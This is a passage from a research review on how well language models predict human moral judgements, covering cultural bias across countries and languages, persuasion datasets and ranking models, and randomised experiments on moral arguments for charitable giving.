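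Both results can be true because the studies measure different things. None of Takemoto's nine factors concerns loyalty or sanctity, so a model could come closer to people's judgements about how many lives to save while becoming more lenient about disloyal employees. Size and capability also differ. Takemoto found that newer models were no closer to people's judgements once size and reasoning were taken into account, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that some updates moved models further away.

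Both findings also have weaknesses. Takemoto generated scenarios by the 2024 method that Oh and Demberg criticised. If the options were still unbalanced, part of the trend may arise because the order of the options affects larger models less. Kirgis bases the claim about capability mainly on a plot of the models' positions, does not test the trend statistically, and calls the results preliminary. Neither study covers the much stronger models released during 2026.

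### The same verdict for different reasons

A model's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to why it gives a verdict, and even less reliable as a guide to why people do. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Google's PaLM 2 often justified saving the smaller group on the grounds that fewer people would die, although that choice meant more people would die.

Looking inside a model is more informative. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of 14 models as they processed vignettes about each moral foundation. They isolated a pattern for each foundation, such as loyalty, by subtracting the average activity for other vignettes. Adding a pattern back while a model was answering shifted its moral judgements in predictable ways. This is good evidence about what the models' judgements depend on,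 but people's judgements could depend on something else.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested for that difference. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People in two earlier studies had rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher had five language models give the same ratings, with 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story.

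The models' average character ratings rose and fell with people's across the four versions, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in one of the two comparisons. The motives were another matter. This table shows how much each rating changed, on average, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
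|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People rated a doctor's character more highly if the doctor reported the fraud, but they were no more likely to think the doctor wanted to help others, and they suspected the doctor of more hostility towards the colleague. All five models treated reporting as a sign of wanting to help. This error is most striking in DeepSeek-V3, which predicted the change in the character rating almost exactly.

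Rescaling the ratings doesn't solve this, because multiplying GPT-4o's changes by 0.54 would correct its character rating but still leave an increase of 1.4 points for helping others, where people's ratings showed none. People who saw more hostility rated the doctor's character lower, but this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

The study covers a single scenario and older models, and Wu and Dreher did not register their analyses in advance. But one clear case is enough to show that accurate verdicts don't guarantee accurate reasons. A good predictor's output is evidence of what people will say in situations like those tested. An explanation should also help predict what happens when someone changes one of the causes.

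If a hospital wanted its staff to think better of colleagues who report fraud, the human ratings suggest it could reassure staff that these colleagues aren't acting out of spite. GPT-4o's ratings give little reason to try this, since they show no extra suspicion of hostility when the doctor reports the fraud. The hospital would need an experiment to find out whether the reassurance works, because the human ratings only show that suspicion and harsher verdicts are correlated.

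## Whose moral judgements the models predict

A model can predict moral judgements well on average and still do much worse for some groups than for others. Here, "bias" means a difference in error between groups, such as larger errors in predicting Nigerians' opinions than Canadians'.

People also call a model biased when it repeats a prejudice, even if its prediction is accurate. If 40% of a town's residents think it is acceptable for landlords to turn away immigrants, a model that predicts 40% is accurate but repeats a prejudice. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between design bias, which comes from how people build a system, and social bias, which already exists in society. Captioning software that can't transcribe women's voices has a design bias, while software that associates men with doctors and women with nurses has a social bias.

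Removing one kind of bias can create the other, as in this invented example:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who think landlords may turn away immigrants | 40% | 5% |
| Prediction of an accurate model | 40% | 5% |
| Prediction after retraining against prejudice | 5% | 5% |
| Error after retraining | 35 points | 0 points |

The retraining removes the prejudice from the predictions, but all of the resulting errors are in the predictions for Town A. Adding survey data from Town A would correct these errors but bring the prejudice back. A pollster needs the accurate model, but a letting agent shouldn't use it to decide how to treat applicants.

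Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, found that patterns of word use in ordinary text contain social norms about what to do and what to avoid, as well as negative stereotypes. This makes it hard to train a model on the norms without also training it on the stereotypes.

### Who labelled the examples

Most of Delphi's training data came from Social Chemistry, a dataset that 137 crowdworkers helped make. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) report in *Social Chemistry 101* that 89% of these workers were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Their gender and education correlated only weakly with their ratings (about 0.1 or less). Background could still matter, since almost nobody in the group had recently arrived from another country. According to *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), the workers behind Social Bias Frames, a smaller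 source of Delphi's data, were 82% white, 63% liberal and 20% conservative.

Santy and colleagues tested whether such labels fit some people better than others. They had 612 volunteers from many countries rate 300 acts from Social Chemistry, averaged the ratings within each group, and correlated those averages with the original labels and with two models' predictions:

| Volunteers | Number of ratings | Original labels | Delphi | GPT-4 |
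|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| From "Confucian" countries, such as China | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| From African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| From Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Native speakers of other languages | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

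The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the groups supplied very different numbers of ratings. English-speaking countries supplied nearly 28 ratings per act and Latin America fewer than one. A single person's rating is much noisier than an average of 28, so even a perfectly fair model would correlate less with the Latin American ratings.

A standard formula gives a rough correction. If *k* is the number of ratings per act and *α* measures how well raters in a group agree, then

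measured correlation ≈ real correlation × √*R*, where *R* = *kα* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*α*).

For native English speakers, *k* is about 24 and *α* is 0.51, so *R* is 0.96. For the other volunteers, *k* is about 7 and *α* is 0.40, so *R* is 0.83. The corrected correlations with the original labels are 0.77 and 0.68, which suggests that the labels fit native English speakers better. The corrected correlations with GPT-4 are 0.72 and 0.70, so most of its apparent bias toward native English speakers may be noise. The Latin American data are too sparse for a reliable correction.

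### Estimates for 48 countries

Much larger samples are available for moral values in general. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The survey measures concern for care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 1 to 5.

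*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers adjusted the survey data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer, repeating each question ten times, and ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. They combined a model's errors on all six values into a single distance for each country, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto did with the nine Moral Machine factors. A distance of 1 could mean that the model was off by 0.41 points on every value, or by a full point on one value and correct on the rest.

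The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. Their errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail told UMass Amherst (2026), in *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that models portray less Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Dolan's account and the study's abstract don't give the average error in scale points, so they are better evidence of the error's direction than of its practical importance.

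The researchers call this stereotyping, but a simpler failure, not distinguishing between countries, could produce the same pattern. If the true averages are 3.5 in the United States and 4.3 in Nigeria, and a model estimates 3.8 for both, it overestimates the United States by 0.3 points and underestimates Nigeria by 0.5. The difference matters because rescaling can correct estimates that are too close together, but not a wrong ranking.

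Zewail and colleagues found the same pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries, so it does not depend on one questionnaire. Their main survey was online, and its participants may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. If they are also more Western in outlook, the models' errors for whole populations could be even larger.

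Other subjects may show a different pattern. On family and gender roles, for instance, models weren't consistently more accurate for Western countries.

### Asking in the local language

Zewail and colleagues tested whether models draw on local opinion when questioned in a local language, such as Egyptian opinion when the question is in Arabic. They used new data from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and put the questions to both people and models in local languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

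Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, studied the effect of language alone. Without naming a country, they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 actions were, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that two international surveys had used in each country. They averaged ten answers per question and language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language, so Switzerland's score was 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

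GPT-4o-mini's answers changed with the language, but they didn't reliably move towards the views of the people who speak it. They matched survey answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Elsewhere, the result depended on the subject:

| Actions | How the model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes, fares or benefits; taking bribes | Harsher almost everywhere, with little variation |
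| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to Western averages in every language |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West |
| Political violence | More accepting, with more variation between countries |

The study contradicts itself about the direction of the model's error on homosexuality, abortion and similar subjects. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but also places the model's answers in the Western range. The surveys show higher acceptance in Western countries, so the model was probably too accepting.

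Some of the apparent convergence also comes from the method. The surveys in Argentina and Mexico were entirely in Spanish, so the two countries receive identical model scores, and Spain's score is nearly the same. This makes Spain look closer to Latin America than it would if the model had estimated each country separately. The method can't test whether a model captures differences between Argentines and Mexicans.

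Translation also changes how models respond to the moral content of a dilemma. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) measured how strongly words related to care, loyalty and other moral values predicted models' verdicts. The effects differed between languages and only partly matched known cultural differences.

### Training text and later training

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Which Humans?* tested models on thinking rather than morality, and found that their answers most resembled those of people from WEIRD societies. The more culturally distant a society was from these, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people (*r* = −0.70).

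This fits the idea that models are less accurate about places that appear less in their training data. Mohammad Atari, who worked on the 48-country study, told Dolan that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a free press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. But those countries are also rich and Western, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of what their newspapers publish.

Later training may also matter. Developers often have people rate a chatbot's answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer, partly to make it polite and safe. Atari suspects that this adds to the errors because many of the raters are Western. In an earlier test described by IT Brief New Zealand, his team translated survey questions into Spanish and used newer models, but the results barely changed. He therefore blamed the training text and the human ratings rather than the use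 of English. Training a chatbot not to encourage lawbreaking could also explain GPT-4o-mini's harsh answers on fare-dodging and taxes, though Vicario and colleagues did not test this.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions often matched country survey results better, although they could still miss the views of under-represented communities.

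The developer's location may also have an effect. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and between languages. However, *Faithful or evasive?* cites research in which Chinese and American models grouped more by their later training than by their developer's country. To separate these causes, researchers would need to test the same model before and after each stage of training.

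### Delphi and human rights

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They combined 38 templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements. They counted any departure from the expected answer as bias.

Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. It failed on 6.07% of those about identities based on wealth and class, including poor and homeless people, and also failed more often on those about people from regions in conflict. It made no errors about gender or sexual orientation. Some failures concerned wealthy or beautiful people, perhaps because writers seldom mention wealth or beauty except to criticise it.

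The researchers then changed "have the right" to "should have the right". They also repeated both tests on Delphi+, the version they had retrained on corrected answers to the public's questions:

| | "Have the right" | "Should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Changing "have" to "should have" in statements about people's rights removed about 85% of Delphi's failures. "Have" is ambiguous, because someone who believes that North Koreans should be free to criticise their government might still deny that they have that right today. Some of the original failures may therefore be accurate descriptions of the world. With "should have", Delphi still failed on 0.2% of the statements, including some about homeless people and people from North Korea, and these failures are harder to excuse.

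Retraining nearly halved the failures on the original wording, but adding the extra word reduced failures more. The new data included about 13,000 queries on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other identities. At least three annotators checked each query. These additions probably corrected some real prejudice. But if they also taught Delphi+ to affirm rights that people lack in practice, they made it less accurate about the world while improving its score.

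The test can't show whether Delphi+ became better or worse at predicting people's judgements, because it measured answers against the Universal Declaration and not a survey. To find out, researchers could ask people in several countries about a sample of the statements and compare each model's errors in predicting each country's answers.

### Naming the population and using local data

Naming a population sometimes helps a model predict that population's moral judgements. Delphi classed greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France but rude in Vietnam. But it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. Zewail and colleagues named the country in every prompt and still found large differences in accuracy, so naming a population can't make up for gaps in what a model has learned about it.

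Training with local people may supply some of that knowledge. A Russian news report by Герцен (2026), *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, describes research in which two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, reproduced the Russian context more accurately after further training in Russia. This is weak evidence about moral judgements, because understanding a local context is different from predicting what people there think is wrong.

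A small local survey is a more direct remedy. If answers on the scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 1, the average from a random sample of 100 people is usually within 0.2 points of the true one, which is close enough to detect an error of half a point. But a correction for one value may not work for another. If a model overestimates care and underestimates purity in the same country, shifting both estimates by the same amount will make one of them worse. Researchers therefore need some local answers about each value they want to predict.

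## What makes an argument persuasive, and how models rank arguments

To predict which arguments will persuade people, researchers need data on how well many different arguments have worked, and "worked" can mean several things.

### Four properties of an argument

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Its perceived convincingness is how persuasive readers say it is. An argument can also change what people say they believe or what they do.

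Suppose a fundraiser goes door to door arguing that people ought to give £50 for mosquito nets, because £50 of nets saves a child's life. Someone who already gives every month may find this very convincing without changing their opinion or their donations. A neighbour comes to agree that people ought to give, but never does. Another neighbour pays the £50 just to end the conversation. However much money the argument raises, it is unsound if £50 of nets doesn't save a child's life.

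Raters can prefer an argument without knowing whether it is sound. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) showed raters two arguments for compulsory physical education. One claimed that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from lack of exercise, and the other attacked the children of rich parents. Four of the five raters preferred the first, and one explained that it "uses statistics". Habernal and Gurevych had told raters not to judge truth, so nobody had to check the figure. Even if the figure is right, the conclusion follows only if school lessons would prevent some of the deaths.

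A model trained on such choices learns what raters like. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) score texts on 15 dimensions, such as evidence and emotion. They point out that these scores don't show whether a claim is true or an inference is valid.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Habernal and Gurevych used pairs because they considered a score for a single argument too subjective. The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each argument a single number for its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

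*P*(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

This is the choice model from the driverless-car example, with one number for the whole argument instead of a weighted sum of features.

Suppose 30 people compare each pair of three arguments for eating less meat. The strengths that fit their choices best are *a* = 1.39, *b* = 0.69 and *c* = 0, which make e^*a*, e^*b* and e^*c* about 4, 2 and 1:

| Pair | Votes | Predicted chance that the first one wins |
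|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 4/(4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 2/(2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | 24 to 6 | 4/(4 + 1) = 80% |

Only the differences between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to zero. A's strength measures how persuasive A is compared with B and C, so A may be the best of three bad arguments and persuade nobody.

The first two rows are enough to predict the last one, because multiplying odds of 2 to 1 by 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1. A researcher with 1,000 arguments therefore doesn't need votes on all 499,500 pairs. But this assumes that people's choices are transitive. If C had beaten A by 20 to 10, each argument would have won 30 of its 60 votes. The model would then give all three the same strength and predict 50% for every pair, even though every pair has a clear favourite.

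Habernal and Gurevych checked for such circles. They left out ties, started with the most reliable votes, and had to discard about 35 of 400 pairs per topic to get a consistent order. Perceived convincingness therefore nearly forms a ranking, at least among arguments for the same side.

The Bradley–Terry model can't score an argument that nobody has compared with another. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) avoids this problem by predicting an argument's strength from its text, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

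When a language model compares two arguments, its choice may depend on which one it reads first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) allows for this by adding a number β to the difference in strength. With β = 0.2, the first of two equally strong arguments would win 55% of the time. Fitting β along with the strengths keeps the order of presentation from distorting the ranking.

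### Three sources of data

Habernal and Gurevych took short arguments from two debate websites, on subjects such as abortion, gay marriage and plastic bottles. Five raters judged each of 16,927 pairs. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, so raters couldn't just pick the side they agreed with. Two-thirds of the raters had no view on the topic and 20% already agreed with the arguments, so most of the votes came from people with no opposing opinion to change. The other 14% disagreed.

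In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues studied changes in stated belief on the Reddit forum Change My View. People there post an opinion, explain it in at least 500 characters and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta and explains why. The researchers collected more than 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. They paired successful arguments with unsuccessful ones from the same discussion that used similar vocabulary, then tested whether models could predict which had earned the delta. Both arguments in a pair address the same person and the same opinion, which rules out many other explanations for why only one succeeded.

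However, a delta can mean several things. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes posters who abandon their view from those who modify it and those who merely concede a good point, but all of them award the same delta.

Persuasion for Good, a dataset from 2019, contains 1,017 online conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*). The outcome is the amount the other person donated.

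### How often models pick the winner

Convincingness is fairly easy to predict. In 2016, a conventional classifier using about 64,000 features picked the more convincing argument in 78% of pairs, on topics left out of its training. A simpler version that used only words and short phrases got 65%, and a good human rater got 93% in a pilot study. In tests by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 86% without training on the task. The task is easier than it sounds because Habernal and Gurevych had removed ties and inconsistent votes, leaving 11,650 pairs.

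Deltas are much harder to predict. Tan and colleagues reached 65.1% accuracy with features that compare a reply's wording with the original post's, while a model that used only the reply's words reached 59.6%. Since then, researchers have mostly used language models to describe the replies and a smaller model to learn which descriptions are associated with winning a delta.

Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, compare pairs drawn from 300 exchanges and list how they differed. A larger model grouped the answers into 29 features of replies, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. GPT-5.4 mini then scored other replies from 0 to 10 on each feature, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression on 400 pairs to weight the scores.

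Labruna and colleagues fixed the features in advance. Their models scored each reply from 1 to 10 on each of six strategies, including justification, distraction and attacks on someone's reputation. A small neural network combined the scores. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of eight qualities from psychological research, such as how interesting or truthful a comment seems.

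All three studies tested their methods on essentially the same 800 or so pairs from the forum:

| Method | Tested by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, asked directly | Arnaudo and colleagues | 56.9% |
| Choosing the longer reply | Arnaudo and colleagues | 59.3% |
| 29 features found by language models | Arnaudo and colleagues | 62.6% |
| Hand-made features from 2016 | Arnaudo and colleagues | 63.8% |
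| Six strategies, scored by OpenAI's o3 | Labruna and colleagues | 64.5% |
| Eight qualities, rated by Google's Gemma 2 | Hoang and colleagues | 82.3% |

Apart from the last row, accuracy has barely improved since 2016, despite a decade of progress in language models. Asking GPT-5.4 mini directly worked no better than choosing the longer reply. Memory of the old threads doesn't seem to have helped it, since telling it which forum the replies came from didn't change its accuracy.

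The 82.3% is probably inflated. Gemma 2 got only 56.9% when asked directly which comment was more persuasive. To get the ratings, Hoang and colleagues put the successful and the unsuccessful comment in the same prompt, and they don't report shuffling the order. If the successful comment usually came first and the model rated first comments differently, that difference alone would be enough to identify it. Labruna and colleagues found that their models strongly favoured whichever message came second, so they scored each message separately.

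The models tested by Labruna and colleagues also did better when they saw the original post. When they scored each reply for persuasiveness, they were right 59% to 62% of the time with the post and 54% to 57% without it. The strategy method was slightly more accurate on religion and ethics (66% to 68%, depending on the model) than on economics and politics (59% to 65%), but each topic had fewer than 240 pairs, so much of this difference could be chance.

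Even 65% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because every test pair contains a winning reply, while few comments on the forum are winners. In a sample of the forum's comments annotated for *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling, only 2.3% had earned a delta. If a model flagged 65% of the winning comments and 35% of the others, only about 4% of the comments it flagged would be winners.

### Convincing is not the same as changing minds

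In tests by Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 86% of the convincingness pairs correctly but only 53% of the forum replies, where guessing would get 50%. The forum task is also harder because the replies are matched for vocabulary and the model judged them one at a time. Even so, a model that is good at predicting which argument raters prefer isn't necessarily good at predicting which one will change someone's mind.

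GPT-4o did even worse on data from Anthropic, in which readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Gong and colleagues counted a reader as persuaded if the rating moved by more than one point in the argument's direction. Their published results imply that about a third of the cases met this standard, but GPT-4o predicted persuasion in 99% of cases, and its accuracy was 33%. Always predicting "not persuaded" would have been 67% accurate, better than any model in the comparison.

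Predictions of donations are harder to assess. Labruna and colleagues predicted donations from the persuader's messages with a root mean squared error of 4.63, compared with 102 and 152 for two prompts that asked a model for the amount. Errors above 100 suggest that the model sometimes gave absurd amounts, so beating these prompts is weak evidence that the method predicts well. Predicting the average donation for everyone would be a better baseline.

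### What people and models respond to

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared which replies persuade posters and which persuade models. They told eight language models to answer as the poster and say whether a reply had changed their view. Half of the replies had earned a delta. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was the most accurate. They agreed with each other considerably more than with the posters.

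The researchers then estimated how features of a reply affected its chances with each audience:

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | More persuaded | More persuaded |
| Links to other sites | More persuaded | More persuaded |
| Different vocabulary from the post | More persuaded | Less persuaded |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | More persuaded | No clear effect |
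| "We" and "our" | No clear effect | Less persuaded |

The vocabulary result matches Tan and colleagues' finding that difference from the original post was the best single predictor of success. Both results come from the same forum data, so this isn't independent confirmation. But it suggests that models do badly here because they give higher ranks to replies that stay close to what the poster has already said, when posters reward replies that bring in something new.

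Models may also give too much weight to credentials. Replies that combined logic, emotion and appeals to credibility earned a delta 57% of the time, but the models accepted 66% of them on average. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes of belief in conversations between people and GPT-5. The same was true in 750 earlier debates.

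The wording of a model's instructions can affect its verdict more than the argument does. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when Chen and colleagues told it to play the poster, and about 20% when they told it to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Evidence is the feature that recurs most often across studies. Arnaudo and colleagues found that features related to evidence and cases were more closely associated with winning than features related to tone. Gong and colleagues found that signs of evidence were associated with success both in the convincingness ratings and on the forum, whereas signs of logical structure mattered a great deal in the ratings but had no clear effect on the forum. Hoang and colleagues found that truthfulness was among the weakest predictors, perhaps because the forum's comments differ little in accuracy.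 In addition, their model rated only whether a comment seemed true.

### The same argument, different audiences

A Bradley–Terry ranking gives each argument a single strength score for all readers. Suppose 80% of religious readers prefer a religious argument for eating less meat to an environmental one, but only 10% of secular readers do. If 60% of the audience is religious, the religious argument wins 52% of the votes. If half the audience is religious, it wins 45% and drops to second place, even though each group's preferences are the same. Ranking the arguments separately for each group would avoid this, but researchers would need to know which group each reader belongs to.

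People also differ in how much they change their minds. Moore and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each of GPT-5's messages, then sorted 84 participants into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. One group of 44 moved about 4 points towards GPT-5's side on average, and the other 40 moved about 44 points. The overall average of 23 points is far from the average of either group. Some of this difference may come from the conversations, since GPT-5 adapted its messages and the claims varied.

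It is hard to predict who will be persuaded. Tan and colleagues tried to predict from a post alone whether its author would change their mind. Given one author who did and one who didn't, their model would rank them correctly 54% of the time, and people in a pilot study did no better than guessing. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) tries to improve such predictions by giving a model a profile of the poster based on their earlier posts.

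### Which problems more data would solve

With 800 test pairs, an accuracy of 63% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. About 9,000 pairs would reduce the margin to 1 point. More data would also help to distinguish between audiences if it included information about the readers.

The forum's posters have accepted that they may be wrong and asked strangers to argue with them. Someone who never asked for a debate about abortion may react quite differently to the same reply. Collecting more threads from the forum wouldn't solve this problem, because they would come from the same kind of poster.

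Collecting more deltas would not recover the information that a delta leaves out. A reply without one may have failed completely, or it may have shifted the poster's view slightly without earning one. Chen and colleagues note that the poster may also have changed their mind later in the same exchange. Ratings of the poster's view before and after each reply would capture more of this than millions of extra yes-or-no labels.

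The most serious problem is that replies are not randomly assigned, because writers choose which posts to answer, when to answer them and what to say. Tan and colleagues found that in busy discussions the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and early replies did better even among first-time participants. They don't claim that any of their findings show what causes persuasion.

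An invented example shows how misleading such data can be. Suppose experts win 30% of the time and novices 10%, whatever the length of their replies. There are equally many of each, but 80% of the experts' replies are long and only 20% of the novices' are:

| | Long replies | Short replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share written by experts | 80% | 20% |
| Share that win | 26% | 14% |

Long replies win 26% of the time and short replies 14%, although length itself has no effect. A novice who padded out a reply would gain nothing. Collecting a million more replies would only measure the two rates more precisely.

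*ARGUS* tests whether storytelling is associated with success in 963,253 comments, while controlling for length and allowing each author a different success rate. These statistical adjustments account for authors who are persuasive whatever they write, but not for authors who tell a story only when they have first-hand experience of the subject, because the experience might be what persuades. To separate the effect of the story from that of the experience, researchers have to randomly assign readers to either the story or the same points without it.

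## Experiments on which moral arguments work

Without random assignment, an argument for giving to charity can seem to work merely because generous people are more likely to read it. Let *Y*₁ be what a person gives after reading the argument and *Y*₀ what the same person would have given without it. The argument's effect on that person is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but nobody can observe both amounts. Comparing readers with non-readers gives

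difference in giving = average effect on readers + (average *Y*₀ of readers − average *Y*₀ of non-readers).

If readers would have given $30 anyway and non-readers $20, an argument with no effect appears to raise donations by $10. Random assignment makes this pre-existing difference zero on average, because chance decides who reads the argument. The result is only an average, so an experiment can show that an argument raised a group's donations but not which members it influenced.

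### A drowning child and a photograph

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we ought to save a child drowning in a shallow pond in front of us, we also ought to help distant children in extreme poverty. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020), which Singer co-wrote, tested a version of this argument against an emotional appeal. The version tested added that distant children may move us less because humans evolved in small groups. The emotional appeal showed a picture of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped.

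The researchers randomly assigned 1,260 Americans to five groups. Everyone had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it to give away. These are the results for the 975 people who passed checks on attention and speed:

| What people read | People | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 196 | $35.66 |
| Argument | 197 | $41.83 |
| Aisha | 200 | $45.51 |
| Aisha, then argument | 195 | $43.94 |
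| Argument, then Aisha | 187 | $47.40 |

The argument raised donations by $6.17. This was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks only for an increase. A conventional 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from −$0.33 to $12.67. The emotional appeal raised donations by $9.85, which was not significantly more than the argument did. The interval for the difference runs from −$2.90 to $10.26, so this doesn't show that the two work equally well.

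Both appeals also opened with the same paragraph about sick and hungry children and the agencies that know how to help them. The control group read nothing similar, so some or all of the $6.17 may come from that paragraph rather than from the argument about the pond. A control group that read only the shared paragraph would have separated the two effects.

### Failed arguments and a contest

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel initially found arguments less effective. In *Narrative but Not Philosophical Argument Motivates Giving to Charity* (2018), Schwitzgebel and McVey gave each of 918 online workers an argument like Singer's, a true story, both, or a passage from a school physics textbook. Participants had a 10% chance of receiving $10 and chose how much of it to donate. The story, which Schwitzgebel reprints in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing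 Research Participants* (2022), is about Mamtha, a ten-year-old whose family was enslaved in a sand mine until a charity helped free them.

The physics readers gave $3.97 on average, the argument readers $4.17, the story readers $4.70 and those who read both $5.04. The title of the 2018 report is worded more strongly than these results justify. The argument readers gave about 21 cents more than the physics readers (95% interval −38 to +79 cents), so the argument may have increased giving nearly as much as the story seemed to. The story readers gave 53 cents more than the argument readers (interval −5 cents to $1.10).

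Later results strengthened the evidence for this pattern. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments in which every narrative raised donations but only some arguments did. The typical increase was about $1. It remains unclear what made the stories work. Mamtha's story has a named child, an obvious villain and a happy ending, all of which the argument lacks.

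The researchers may have been bad at writing arguments, so Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, for an argument that would raise more donations than a control text about physics. Entries could be up to 500 words and could not tell stories or mention particular people. Schwitzgebel reports that they picked 20 of about 100 entries and showed each to about 120 people. Average donations ranged from $2.22 to $3.54. The best five went into a second round with about 335 new readers each. Readers of these arguments gave averages of $3.32 to $3.98, compared with $2.58 for the 471 people who read the physics text.

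All five arguments beat the control, so Schwitzgebel's earlier failures don't show that philosophical arguments can't raise donations. In the winning argument, Singer and Lindauer claimed that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight, and argued that the suffering of poor children "must matter more than one-thousandth as much".

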